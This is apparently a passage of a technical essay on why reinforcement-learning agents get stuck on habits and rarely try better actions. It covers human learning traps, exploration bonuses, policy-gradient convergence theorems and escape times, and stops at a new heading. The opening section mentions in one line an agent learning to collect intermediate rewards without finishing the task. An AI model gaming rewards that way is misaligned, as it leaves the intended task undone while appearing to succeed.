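In a task with 20 steps and two options at each, the odds of success depend heavily on how often the agent chooses correctly. An agent that is right 60 per cent of the time at every step succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts, while an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time succeeds in 12 per cent of attempts. A bad habit is far worse than random choice. If the agent's habit is wrong at every step and it picks at random 10 per cent of the time, it makes each correct choice with probability 0.05, and its chance of getting every step right is about one in $10^{26}$. Similar arithmetic applies to language models on hard problems when the only score comes at the end of a long answer.

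One remedy is to reward each correct choice. The agent then makes at most one mistake per choice before it knows the sequence. Another is to start the agent near the end, with 19 choices already made correctly, and move the starting point back each time it succeeds. Each stage takes two attempts on average, so the agent learns the whole sequence in about 40 attempts. But someone has to know the correct steps, or at least be able to place the agent partway along them. The agent can also learn to collect the rewards for intermediate steps without finishing the task.

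Cleverer exploration helps only if the task gives some information along the way. If a wrong choice ends the attempt at once, an agent that tries every alternative it hasn't ruled out will fail at most 20 times. But if every attempt runs to the end without revealing which choice was wrong, the agent has to test whole sequences, about half a million on average.

### Avoidance and the hot stove effect

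Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe a bias that comes from repeating what has worked. They call it the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards won't sit on a cold one either. A learner that overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, but a learner that underrates an option avoids it and so doesn't find out that it is better than expected. The bias works particularly against new and risky options. A learner could therefore appear to dislike risk only because of how it collects evidence.

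Denrell and March found that the bias is weaker when learning is slow, imprecise or forgetful. Suppose a learner's current estimate for the risky option is 0.6. With a step size of 0.5, one failure lowers it to 0.3, and the learner switches to the safe option. With a step size of 0.1, it falls only to 0.54, and the learner tries the risky option again. But a slow learner also stays longer with options that really are bad.

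Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias appears even when a bad impression makes the learner take fewer samples rather than stop sampling completely. In his example, payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of learners end up with an average below zero.

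The reason is that a bad first impression is followed by fewer samples, so it counts for more in the final average. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more samples dilute them, and the expected final average is 1/6. If they average −1, only one more sample follows, and the expected final average is −2/3. Learners that start from accurate prior beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule have no bias on average. But Denrell shows that when both the payoffs and those prior beliefs follow normal distributions, more than half of these learners still end up with a belief below the prior average. In both cases the error fades if the learner keeps sampling, but not if it avoids the action completely.

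*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* applies the same reasoning to anxiety. A person who avoids coffee shops out of fear doesn't find out that nothing bad happens there. The paper argues that avoidance can preserve the belief that coffee shops are dangerous but can't strengthen it, so avoidance explains why a fear lasts but not how it grew. Exposure therapy supplies the missing evidence by gradually bringing the person closer to what they fear.

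### Learning traps in people

In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) studied what they call *learning traps*, stable false beliefs that survive a lot of experience. They developed a task with cartoon bees, and Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) used a modified version in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*. Their participants played beekeepers and chose whether to approach or avoid each bee. Approaching a friendly bee earned 1 point, approaching a dangerous one lost 3, and avoiding a bee gave 0.

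The bees differed in their legs, wings and body pattern. A bee was dangerous only if it combined two particular features, for instance two legs and a dotted body. A player who avoids every two-legged bee never gets stung but also misses the friendly two-legged bees with striped bodies. In a block of 16 bees, this rule earns 8 points and the correct rule earns 12. The player gets the expected 1 point for every approach and the expected 0 for every avoidance, so there is no prediction error to correct the rule.

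The task had 96 learning trials and then 16 test trials without feedback. After every choice, some participants learned what kind of bee they had seen, while others learned this only if they had approached it. The table shows how many of the 75 people in each group used a one-feature rule in the test.

| Order of the first bees | Feedback after every choice | Feedback only after approach |
|---|---|---|
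| Random | 5.3% | 21.3% |
| Arranged so that one feature seems to predict danger | 8% | 42.7% |

In the second row, participants met dangerous bees before they had seen every kind of friendly one. The missing kind then appeared six times, but it shared a feature with the dangerous bees, and people who avoided it learned nothing about it. Feedback after every choice largely prevented this trap. The evidence for feedback is weaker in the paper's regression over all the blocks, which shows no significant overall effect and only a borderline change across blocks ($p = 0.049$). The order in which participants met the bees had a much stronger effect.

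Repeats of the original experiment provide better evidence for the effect of feedback. FORRT's *The limits of learning*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists two successful ones. In one, the effect was smaller than in the original, with a standardised difference of 0.46 compared with 0.60.

People don't get out of the trap easily. Rich and Gureckis tried giving individual bees unique features, adding randomness to the outcomes and hiding some of the features, but none of these changes made the trap less common. When Liu, Newell and colleagues showed participants every kind of friendly bee before the first dangerous one, 28.9 per cent still used a one-feature rule, no fewer than with a random order. But in two of three experiments in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024), people with the false belief were more likely to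 escape it when they could see another person's choices.

A bias can last without a bad experience. *Biased Preferences Through Exploitation* reports three experiments in which participants first saw evidence that made one of two equally good options look better, and could then choose freely. The bias lasted when most outcomes were positive but not when most were negative. A likely reason is that people whose preferred option keeps giving good results have little reason to check the other one, whereas regular losses lead them to try it.

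People also tend to repeat a choice because they made it last time. In a recent bandit experiment, 56 people made long series of choices between two options whose payoffs sometimes changed without warning. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the choices and removed one factor at a time. Removing expected reward lowered the average probability that the model gave to people's actual choices by 7.3 percentage points, and removing the tendency to repeat lowered it by 5.7. A smaller part of the behaviour was *win-stay-lose-shift*, repeating a choice after a better result than expected and switching after a worse one. The tendency to stay after a win was stronger than the tendency to switch after a loss.

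Switching after a disappointment can break a habit, but not one that yields exactly what the person expects. The participants still did fairly well, averaging 54.0 points per choice, compared with 55.1 for a simulated ideal learner and 49.5 for random choice. The tendency to repeat may also be partly an artefact, since the model would count a choice as repetition if the person had a good reason for it that the model doesn't account for.

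### Exploration methods and what they cost

*Random exploration* is the simplest remedy. Suppose the learner with the unlucky first trial picks at random in 10 per cent of rounds, so that it tries the risky option about once every 20 rounds. On average, it needs three or four more tries before that option has the higher average reward, which takes about 70 rounds. But because the exploration never stops, the learner still takes the safe option in 5 per cent of rounds after it has found the better one. This loses it about 15,000 in reward over a million rounds, compared with 300,000 if it never explored.

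The same amount of randomness harms performance much more in long tasks. An agent that has learned the correct series of 20 choices, but picks at random 10 per cent of the time, completes the series in only 36 per cent of attempts.

*Optimistic starting values* make every untried action look good, so a greedy learner tries them all. How long the optimism lasts depends on how the learner stores it. If its estimate is a plain average of observed rewards, the starting value disappears after the first try, and one unlucky result still makes the learner abandon the option for good. If the learner instead counts the starting value as ten imaginary rewards of 1 for each option, it abandons the risky option only if failures ever outnumber successes by ten, which has a probability of about one in a million. It needs about seven tries of the safe option before that option's estimate drops below 0.8,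 giving up about 2 in reward.

Starting with high value estimates for every action takes few trials when there are two actions but many when there are thousands, because the learner has to try each one to find that its estimate is too high. Once the estimates have fallen, they no longer encourage exploration, so the method doesn't help if an action improves later. In a neural network, the estimate for an action can fall before the agent has tried it, because updates for familiar actions also lower the estimates for unfamiliar ones.

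An *uncertainty bonus* makes an action more attractive the less often the agent has tried it. A common version chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\text{average reward} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried that action. After an unlucky first trial, a learner with this rule returns to the risky option on its fifth choice. The bonus for a neglected action keeps growing, so the agent never gives up on it completely. Over a million rounds it takes the safe option roughly 300 times, which costs about 90 in reward. The difficulty is in counting. An agent that sees camera images may never meet exactly the same situation twice, so it needs some measure of how new a situation is. Such measures can mislead it. If the agent treats whatever it can't predict as new, a screen of random noise can hold its attention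 indefinitely.

People don't seem to use an uncertainty bonus consistently. In the bandit experiment with 56 participants, some preferred the option they knew less about and others avoided it, and on average participants leaned slightly toward avoiding it. These differences were fairly stable across days, and more anxious people avoided the uncertain option more.

An *entropy bonus* is common in policy-gradient methods. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

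$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

The agent maximises $J + \beta H$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus depends only on the policy's probabilities, which the agent always has access to, so it can make an action more likely before the agent ever tries it. But the bonus contains no information about which untried action is better. In the earlier softmax example with a habit, a poor action and a best action, the bonus raises the poor action's probability about twice as fast, in relative terms, as the best action's. $\beta$ must exceed about 0.22 to outweigh the early fall in the best action's probability.

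The bonus also changes the optimal policy, which now makes each action's probability proportional to $e^{\mu_a/\beta}$, so the agent keeps taking actions it knows to be worse. The best policy takes the safe option about 5 per cent of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 43 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$. Programmers can reduce $\beta$ as training goes on, but if they reduce it too fast, exploration again ends too early.

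In some settings, the main burden of exploration falls on other people. A doctor who tries a treatment may help future patients but leave the present one worse off. Slivkins and colleagues make the same point about online platforms, and add that a platform can't force its users to buy and review new products.

Some actions are too dangerous to try even once. Suppose one of a robot's ten possible actions would destroy it. If the robot picks its action at random on 1 per cent of steps, it has about a 63 per cent chance of destroying itself within 1,000 steps. Optimistic starting values and uncertainty bonuses are more dangerous, because they lead the robot to try every action early.

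*Predator or provider?* describes this trade-off for wild animals that meet both dangerous and harmless people. In its computer model, animals that gave more weight to recent encounters were more likely to avoid humans altogether, and once they did, they couldn't learn that staying was safe. Such animals miss food or other benefits where few people are dangerous, but avoiding everyone can be the better policy where even a small number of hunters pose a serious threat.

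Engineers can let a robot make its mistakes in a simulator, or show it recordings of someone else's actions and their results. Both methods depend on how well the simulator or recordings match the real task. Engineers can also remove an action they think is dangerous from the robot's options, but then they can't find out from further training if they were wrong.

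## What convergence theorems guarantee, and how long it takes

Researchers have proved that reinforcement learning finds the best policy, but only for agents that keep trying the better action, so these theorems don't contradict the argument so far. Many of them also describe only what happens after unlimited time. Some arguments about the goals of trained AI systems rely on these theorems.

### What the theorems assume

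The convergence proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep updating its estimate for every action in every situation forever, so it doesn't apply to an agent that always presses button A. An agent that presses B once every million rounds meets the condition, and its estimates become accurate in the limit, but the theorem gives no bound on how long that takes.

Softmax policy gradient meets a similar condition automatically, because a softmax policy keeps every probability above zero. For a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, one best action, exact gradients and a step size of 0.4, Mei and colleagues give the bound

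$$J^* - J_t \le \frac{5}{c^2\,t}$$

where $J^*$ is the best possible expected reward, $J_t$ is the policy's expected reward at step $t$, and $c$ is the lowest probability the best action has at any point in training. If the policy starts with two equally likely actions, $c$ is at least one half and the bound is $20/t$. If $c$ is one in a million, the bound is five trillion divided by $t$. Since the shortfall can't be more than 1 anyway, the bound gives no information for the first five trillion steps. The real time can be much shorter, but the bound shows how much a guarantee of this kind depends on where the policy starts. In tasks with many situations, $c$ can be exponentially small in the number of situations.

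### How natural policy gradient can get stuck

Estimating the gradient from actions sampled from the policy, instead of computing it exactly, can remove the guarantee. In a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0, Chung and colleagues found that some runs of natural policy gradient ended up on the arm with reward 0. They prove that with any fixed baseline below zero and any fixed step size, the agent has a positive probability of taking the worse arm in every round.

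With their baseline of −1, each draw of the worse arm has an error of 1. Write $p$ for the probability of the better arm and $z$ for its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. One draw of the worse arm changes $z$ by

$$-\frac{\alpha}{1-p} \;\text{ (natural policy gradient)} \qquad\qquad -2\alpha p \;\text{ (plain softmax policy gradient)}$$

The natural update always lowers $z$ by at least $\alpha$, while the plain update shrinks as $p$ does. The table shows the better arm's probability after consecutive draws of the worse arm, starting from 0.5 with a step size of 1.

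| Draws of the worse arm | Natural policy gradient | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.000014 | 0.046 |
| 100 | about $10^{-44}$ | 0.005 |

With natural policy gradient, the probability of never drawing the better arm is $0.5 \times 0.88 \times 0.96 \times 0.985 \cdots$, or about 0.41. With the plain update, the better arm's probability after $n$ draws of the worse arm is about $1/(2n)$. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the chance of $n$ such draws in a row shrinks towards zero, roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the learner is certain to try the better arm eventually.

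### The committal rate

Mei and colleagues turn this comparison into a general measure, the *committal rate*. Suppose an agent draws the same action $a$ at every step. If the total probability of the other actions after $t$ steps shrinks like $t^{-\kappa}$, then $\kappa$ is the update rule's committal rate on $a$. Plain softmax policy gradient has a rate of 1. Natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate when rewards are positive, because the remaining probability shrinks exponentially, faster than any power of $t$.

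The agent has a positive probability of drawing $a$ forever only when $\kappa$ is greater than 1, because the probabilities of drawing another action then have a finite sum. When $\kappa$ is 1, the sum is infinite and the agent is certain to draw another action eventually. Plain softmax policy gradient has $\kappa = 1$ because each draw of $a$ raises its logit in proportion to $1-\pi(a)$, so the updates shrink as $\pi(a)$ approaches 1.

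Sampling actions reverses the usual ranking of the methods. With exact gradients, natural policy gradient approaches the best policy exponentially fast, and plain policy gradient only at a rate of $1/t$. With sampled actions, the plain method still converges to the best policy, while the natural one has a positive probability of settling on an inferior action. Mei and colleagues prove that an on-policy learner with no outside information about which actions are best can't both be certain to reach the best policy and approach it faster than $1/t$. Their analysis assumes rewards without noise, which they call a significant limitation.

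Chung and colleagues prove that a learner can avoid getting stuck on a worse action by drawing its actions from a separate distribution that gives every action a large enough probability at each step. Mei and colleagues propose training an ensemble of policies. In the two-armed bandit, 22 per cent of runs failed with the worst of the three step sizes, so five independent runs would all fail about once in 2,000 tries. But an ensemble helps only if some of its members have a realistic chance of finding the better action.

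### Baselines that contain the missing information

In the same two-armed bandit, a baseline strictly between 0 and 1 solves the problem. The worse arm's reward is then below the baseline and the better arm's is above it, so every draw moves the policy towards the better arm.

Choosing the baseline that gives the least noisy updates doesn't guarantee that the agent converges to the best arm. Chung and colleagues prove this for their three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. This baseline can fall below 0.7, and then each draw of the second-best arm makes that arm more likely. Natural policy gradient can settle on the second-best arm permanently, whereas with a different baseline that gives noisier updates, it converges to the best arm with certainty.

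*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient also converges with certainty if the baseline is the policy's true expected reward. Its expected shortfall shrinks as $1/t$. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without this baseline, so reduced noise can't explain the result. According to the paper, the baseline works by making the updates less aggressive. As a habit takes over, the policy's expected reward approaches the habit's own reward, so the error for repeating the habit shrinks towards zero. No action's probability then falls faster than $1/t$, and the agent keeps sampling all of them.

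However, the agent can't work out this baseline from its own experience. If the two-button agent presses B with probability $p$, its true expected reward is $1 + 9p$, slightly more than the 1 it gets from A. With that baseline, even a press of A has a small negative error and moves the policy towards B. But an agent that has only pressed A has an average reward of exactly 1, and it would need to know B's reward to calculate the $9p$. *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls this an oracle baseline.

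When rewards are noisy, the theorem also requires a step size that depends on the true average reward of the drawn action. For tasks with several situations, it assumes the agent has a positive probability of starting in each one.

### Step size and failed runs

Plain softmax policy gradient with sampled actions, which researchers call the *stochastic gradient bandit*, doesn't need an oracle baseline to converge. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gives a bound on its expected shortfall at step $t$:

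$$\mathbb{E}[J^* - J_t] \le \frac{C}{t}, \qquad C = \frac{80\,K^{3/2} R^3}{\Delta^2\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]}$$

Here $K$ is the number of actions, $R$ is the largest possible reward, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best average rewards. Total regret grows only logarithmically with time. The theorem requires a small step size, $\Delta^2/(40K^{3/2}R^3)$, which is about 0.0007 for the two-button task. If B's starting probability is one in a million, $c$ is at most $10^{-6}$, so $C$ is at least $2.8 \times 10^{15}$. The paper warns that the constant can be large when training starts from a bad policy. Baudry and colleagues report a potential problem in the proof and offer a repair for the two-action case.

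*Small steps no more* (2025) removes the limit on the step size. It proves that the stochastic gradient bandit converges to the best action with probability 1 for any constant step size, provided that rewards are bounded and no two actions have the same average reward. An important step in the proof is to show that the agent can't end up drawing only one action:

1. Suppose that from some point on, the agent draws only action $i$. The probabilities of all the other actions must then have a finite sum over time, because otherwise it would keep drawing them.
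2. Each draw of $i$ moves every logit by an amount limited by the probability left for the other actions. The total movement is therefore finite, and all the logits stay within fixed limits.
3. Logits within fixed limits give every action a probability that stays above some positive number. The agent would then draw every action infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

So the agent draws at least two actions infinitely often. If there are only two actions, the expected update always makes the better one more likely, and over unlimited time this drift outweighs the noise.

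Convergence with probability 1 can still take a very long time. In the earlier two-armed bandit with a baseline of −1, the plain update with a step size of 10 cuts the better arm's probability from 0.5 to about 0.000045 if the first draw is the worse arm. The probability then falls slowly enough that the agent is certain to try the better arm eventually, but there is a 71 per cent chance that the next million draws all miss it.

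Baudry and colleagues studied how large the step size can be before regret suffers. For two actions with rewards between −1 and 1, they found a sharp threshold close to $\Delta$. Below it, regret grows logarithmically on every such problem. Above it, there are problems where regret grows roughly as

$$T^{\,1-\Delta/\alpha}$$

over $T$ rounds. With a step size of $2\Delta$ that is about $\sqrt{T}$, and with $5\Delta$ it is about $T^{4/5}$. Setting the step size safely therefore requires knowing something about $\Delta$, which depends on the reward of an action the agent may hardly have tried.

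They also ran 10,000 simulations for each of four step sizes. Each arm gave a reward of 1 or −1, and the arms' average rewards were 0.1 and 0. The table shows the percentage of runs with more regret than an agent that always chose at random.

| Step size | After 5,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | After 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta/2$ | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| $\Delta$ | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
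| $2\Delta$ | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| $5\Delta$ | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

All the percentages fell over time, as the convergence theorem would suggest. But with the largest step size, nearly one run in six was still doing worse than random choice after 20,000 rounds. In most runs, the agent either found the better arm and its regret levelled off, or it hardly ever tried that arm. An average over many runs can therefore be misleading about any single run.

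The failures come from bad luck. In the proof, the better arm gives several rewards of −1 early on, and each one lowers the agent's probability of choosing it. If that probability drops to $1/(2T)$ or less, the agent will more likely than not never try the arm again in the remaining rounds. With a larger step size, it takes fewer bad rewards to push the probability that low.

Baudry and colleagues prove that to guarantee logarithmic regret, the step size must shrink in inverse proportion to the number of actions, $K$, and they conjecture that the critical value is about $2\Delta/K$. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, found that the step size may need to be even smaller. His example has a best action, a second action that is almost as good, and many bad ones. As the bad actions lose probability, the best two gain it, but because of noise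 in their rewards, either one can end up with most of it. By the time the agent rarely chooses the bad actions, it may be choosing the second-best action nearly every time. In this example, the expected regret grows in proportion to time unless the step size is of order $\Delta^2$ or smaller.

Lattimore also proves that regret stays logarithmic in the number of rounds if the step size is somewhat smaller than $\Delta^2$. The regret bound is inversely proportional to the step size, so a smaller, safer step size also means slower learning. That proof uses a continuous-time approximation, but *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves a similar bound for the ordinary step-by-step algorithm. These theorems assume that the policy starts by giving every action the same probability, which is much more favourable than starting with a one-in-a-million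 chance of trying the better action.

### The time to escape a habit

Even without noise or bad luck, it can take a long time for an unlikely action to become common. For two actions under the exact gradient, the time is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the better action's probability and $\Delta$ the reward gap. The better action's advantage is $(1-p)\Delta$ and the habit's is $-p\Delta$. Each logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage, so

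$$\dot\theta_{\text{better}} = \Delta\,p(1-p) \qquad\qquad \dot\theta_{\text{habit}} = -\Delta\,p(1-p)$$

where the dot means the rate of change over time. The difference between the logits is $z$, which therefore grows at the rate $2\Delta p(1-p)$. Since $p$ changes at $p(1-p)$ times the rate of $z$,

$$\dot p = 2\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2 \approx 2\Delta\,p^2 \quad\text{when } p \text{ is small.}$$

Under this approximation, $1/p$ falls at a constant rate of $2\Delta$. It starts at a large value and has to reach 2 for the two actions to be equally likely, so the escape time is

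$$t \approx \frac{1}{2\Delta\,p}$$

with $p$ now standing for the starting probability. Solving the equation without the approximation gives

$$t = \frac{1}{2\Delta}\left[\frac{1-p}{p} - \frac{p}{1-p} + 2\ln\frac{1-p}{p}\right]$$

The two-button task has $\Delta = 9$. If B starts with a probability of 0.01, the approximation gives 5.6 units of time and the exact formula gives 6.0. If B starts at 0.000001, both give about 56,000. With a step size of 0.1, each unit takes ten steps, so the agent needs about 60 steps from the first starting probability and about 560,000 from the second.

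Almost all of this time passes while B is still extremely rare. The second agent needs about 28,000 units, half the total, to raise B's probability from one in a million to two in a million. Once B reaches a probability of 0.01, only six units are left. Someone watching the agent's behaviour would see almost no change for most of training, then a fast switch to B.

A larger reward doesn't compensate for this. Raising B's reward from 10 to 91 makes the gap ten times larger and the escape ten times faster, but making B's starting probability ten times smaller cancels the speedup.

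A learner that picks its actions at random, according to their probabilities, needs even longer on average. Suppose its baseline stays at 1, so that pressing A changes nothing. The first B then takes a million presses on average. With a step size of 0.1, pressing B once multiplies its odds by about six, so the next wait averages about 165,000 presses, and the one after that is about a sixth as long. The total is about 1.2 million presses. Some agents happen to press B early, while others wait several million presses.

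A third action can make the escape slower, as it did in the earlier example where the best action at first lost probability. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give the condition for the best action to gain on a habit with nearly all the probability. Number the actions from best to worst, with the habit as action 2. Then the condition is

$$\frac{\pi(1)}{\pi(3)} \ge \frac{r_2 - r_3}{2\,(r_1 - r_2)}$$

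In a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the best action must be at least four times as likely as the worst. An exact-gradient run on this bandit started from a policy with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The policy first moved towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

### Reweighting surprising successes

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, proposes a small change to the update that gives rare successes more weight and rare failures less. It uses an action's *surprisal*, $-\ln \pi(a)$, which is large when the policy considered the action unlikely. Surprisal times advantage is the action's *delight*. The method multiplies each term of the ordinary policy gradient by

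$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{delight}}}$$

This weight is close to 1 for a rare success, close to 0 for a rare failure, and about one half for a common action. Suppose an agent tries an action that had a probability of 0.01 and gets a reward 1 below the baseline. The surprisal is 4.6, the delight is −4.6 and the weight is about 0.01. The ordinary update would have pushed the policy strongly back towards its usual actions, but this one hardly changes it.

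In one experiment, a network classified handwritten digits, and its only feedback was whether each guess was right. The method closed about half the gap between ordinary policy gradient and a network trained on the correct labels. It also matched or beat the best comparison method on most of 28 simulated control tasks.

Mei and Osband later proved that the method converges to the best policy with exact gradients, for bandits and for longer tasks where the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every situation. In their three-action bandit, it escaped much faster than ordinary policy gradient. The proof doesn't carry over to policies with shared parameters, and they give an example where such a policy can stop at an inferior solution. Even so, they found that a neural network recovered from a bad start faster when trained with the method than with ordinary policy gradient.

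Their bound on the escape time is for a version of the method that drops every action with a negative advantage:

$$t \le \frac{4K}{\Delta\,\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{\pi(\text{habit})}{\pi(\text{best})}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the reward gap between the best action and the habit, and $\varepsilon$ is the combined starting probability of all actions other than the habit. The bound covers the time until either the best action becomes as likely as the habit or the policy leaves the region where the proof applies. Mei and Osband describe the bound as logarithmic in the ratio of these two actions' probabilities, but it also has $\varepsilon$ in the denominator. With two actions, $\varepsilon$ is the better action's probability $p$, so the bound grows at least as fast as $1/p$.

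With two actions, the escape still takes about $1/(2\Delta p)$. The method helps mainly by discounting actions that are worse than the habit, and here there aren't any, so the better action's logit still rises in proportion to $p$. The bound also requires the best action to have at least a $1/K$ share of $\varepsilon$, so it doesn't cover the earlier example where the poor action was 10,000 times as likely as the best one.

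When the agent learns from samples, the weight applies only to actions it has taken. If the two-button agent has never pressed B, the update contains no B term to reweight. When it does press B, the weight is close to 1, compared with one half for a common action, so the success counts about twice as much relative to the habitual action. The agent therefore learns more from pressing B, but it doesn't press B for the first time any sooner.

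Osband (2026) makes the same distinction in *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction*. He writes that exploration methods generate new data, whereas his method determines how much weight rare successes get once they appear. In one experiment, he trained models to reverse a sequence of five symbols, with a positive reward only for a perfect answer and a penalty for partly correct ones. He supplied the rare successes by inserting correct answers into the training data. When one attempt in 1,000 was an inserted answer, only his method made meaningful progress. Two of the comparison methods needed roughly one in 100 or more.

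Giving more weight to surprising successes can also backfire when the success was luck. If an inferior action's reward is noisy, an occasional high reward looks like a discovery and gets a large weight, which Osband calls *false delight*. He reports that the method's performance collapses when the noise is about as large as the reward gap, while ordinary policy gradient gets worse gradually.

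## How an untried action can become more likely anyway

An agent that has never pressed button B can still come to press it often. A similar button may have given high rewards, the agent may be able to predict what B does, or its training data may show someone else pressing B. The earlier arithmetic is correct for an agent that learns only from its own rewards and keeps a separate logit or table entry for every action, but few practical agents do both.

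### Features shared between actions

Suppose an agent faces three buttons: a small red one, a small blue one and a large red one. Its policy has only two parameters, a weight for being red and a weight for being large. A button's logit is the sum of the weights of the features it has, so the small blue button's logit is always 0. If $\phi_a$ lists the features of action $a$ and $\theta$ holds the weights, the policy is

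$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\phi_a \cdot \theta}}{\sum_c e^{\phi_c \cdot \theta}}$$

Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, call this a *log-linear* policy. When the agent draws action $a$, the sampled update changes the weights, which changes the logit of every action $u$ by

$$\Delta z_u = \alpha\,(r-b)\;\phi_u \cdot (\phi_a - \bar\phi)$$

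where $\bar\phi$ is the average of the feature lists, weighted by the policy's probabilities.

Suppose the weight for red starts at 0 and the weight for large at −3.9. The policy then gives each small button a probability of about 49.5 per cent and the large red one about 1 per cent, and the agent has not yet pressed the large one. The table shows how pressing a small button once changes the logits if the step size is 0.1 and the reward is 1 above the baseline.

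| Button | Features (red, large) | Logit after a draw of small red | Logit after a draw of small blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small red | (1, 0) | +0.0495 | −0.0505 |
| Small blue | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Large red | (1, 1) | +0.0485 | −0.0515 |

A good result from the small red button makes the untried large red button about 2.3 per cent more likely, because both are red. A good result from the small blue button makes it about 2.6 per cent less likely. If each button had a separate logit, either result would have slightly lowered the untried button's logit. The calculation doesn't use the untried button's reward, so these changes would be the same whether that reward was 10 or −10.

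Rewards for red can't raise the chance of pressing the large red button above 2 per cent. The two red buttons differ only in the weight for large, so the small one stays about 50 times as likely. But suppose the agent moves to a second room with a small blue button and a large blue one. It presses the large one about once in 50 tries and gets a high reward, so the weight for large goes up. If the weights for red and large both reach 2 and the agent returns to the first room, it will press the large red button 87 per cent of the time, even though it has never pressed it before, because of what it learned from other red buttons and other large buttons.

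Neural networks behave similarly, except that they learn their own features. According to *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020), a small update on one example changes the objective on another in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. An update that helps one example also helps the other if their gradients point in similar directions, but hurts it if they point in opposite directions. *Ray Interference* (2019) gives a very small example of this harm, a bandit with several situations, each with a different rewarded action. Each situation has its own weights, but the situations share one bias term per action. Learning the right action in one situation therefore raises that action's bias in all of them, including those where it is wrong.

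Designers can't simply remove this effect. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a learner can generalise to new situations only if an update on a familiar one also changes its policy in the new ones. Such changes can also do harm. In *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a deep Q-learning network was trained in one room and then in another where the best actions were the opposite, and its performance in the first room collapsed. A learner with completely separate features for the two rooms kept its performance, but such a learner can't carry anything useful between them.

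### When shared features hide the best action

Lin and colleagues show that sharing can keep a learner away from the best action permanently, even in a bandit where it knows every reward and follows the exact gradient. One of their examples has three actions:

| Action | Features | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best | (8, 0) | 12 |
| Middle | (2, 5) | 8 |
| Worst | (2, 1) | 4 |

Weights of 1.5 and 1 would reproduce all three rewards exactly, so the features can represent the problem. But suppose the policy starts out taking the worst action almost every time and gives the best action a tiny probability. The gradient then comes almost entirely from the comparison between the middle action and the worst one. These differ only in their second feature, so the learner raises the second weight. Raising it by 1 adds 5 to the middle action's logit, 1 to the worst action's and nothing to the best action's.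 In the earlier example with separate logits, the poor action eventually became rare enough for the best one to recover. Here the best action falls behind the middle one faster than the worst action does, so the learner settles on the middle action.

*Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions that rule this out. Softmax policy gradient reaches the best action if some choice of weights would rank all the actions in the order of their rewards and the features meet a "non-domination" condition, which the three-action example violates. The paper also compares bandits with four actions and rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6. With one assignment of features, plain softmax policy gradient reached the reward of 9 in about 8.5 million steps, and natural policy gradient reached it in 85. After the features of two actions were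 swapped, the plain method stopped at 8 from the same starting point, while the natural one still reached 9. With a different swap, the plain method reached 9 and the natural one did not.

Whether shared parameters make an untried action more likely depends on the features, the starting policy and the learning rule. Lin and colleagues prove that, with suitable features, the sampled version converges to the best action for any constant step size.

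### Predicting what an untried action will do

An agent can also work out an action's value before trying it, if it has a *model*, meaning a representation of what its actions lead to. Suppose the agent has often reached a storeroom through a door and has learned that being there is worth 10. It then gets a map showing that button B opens a hatch into the same storeroom. With a discount factor of 0.9, the predicted value of pressing B is

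$$r + \gamma V(\text{storeroom}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$$

which is more than the 1 it gets from button A, so it presses B. The map and the value of the storeroom supply what B's reward would have told it. *Model-based* methods make predictions of this kind, while *model-free* methods rely on values or action preferences stored from past experience.

The agent's model can be wrong. If it makes B look worse than it is, the error can last because the agent won't press B, as in the hot stove effect. An agent that builds its model from its own experience also has no records of B, so its prediction for B must come from similar actions or from assumptions the programmer built in.

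### Rats and the taste of salt

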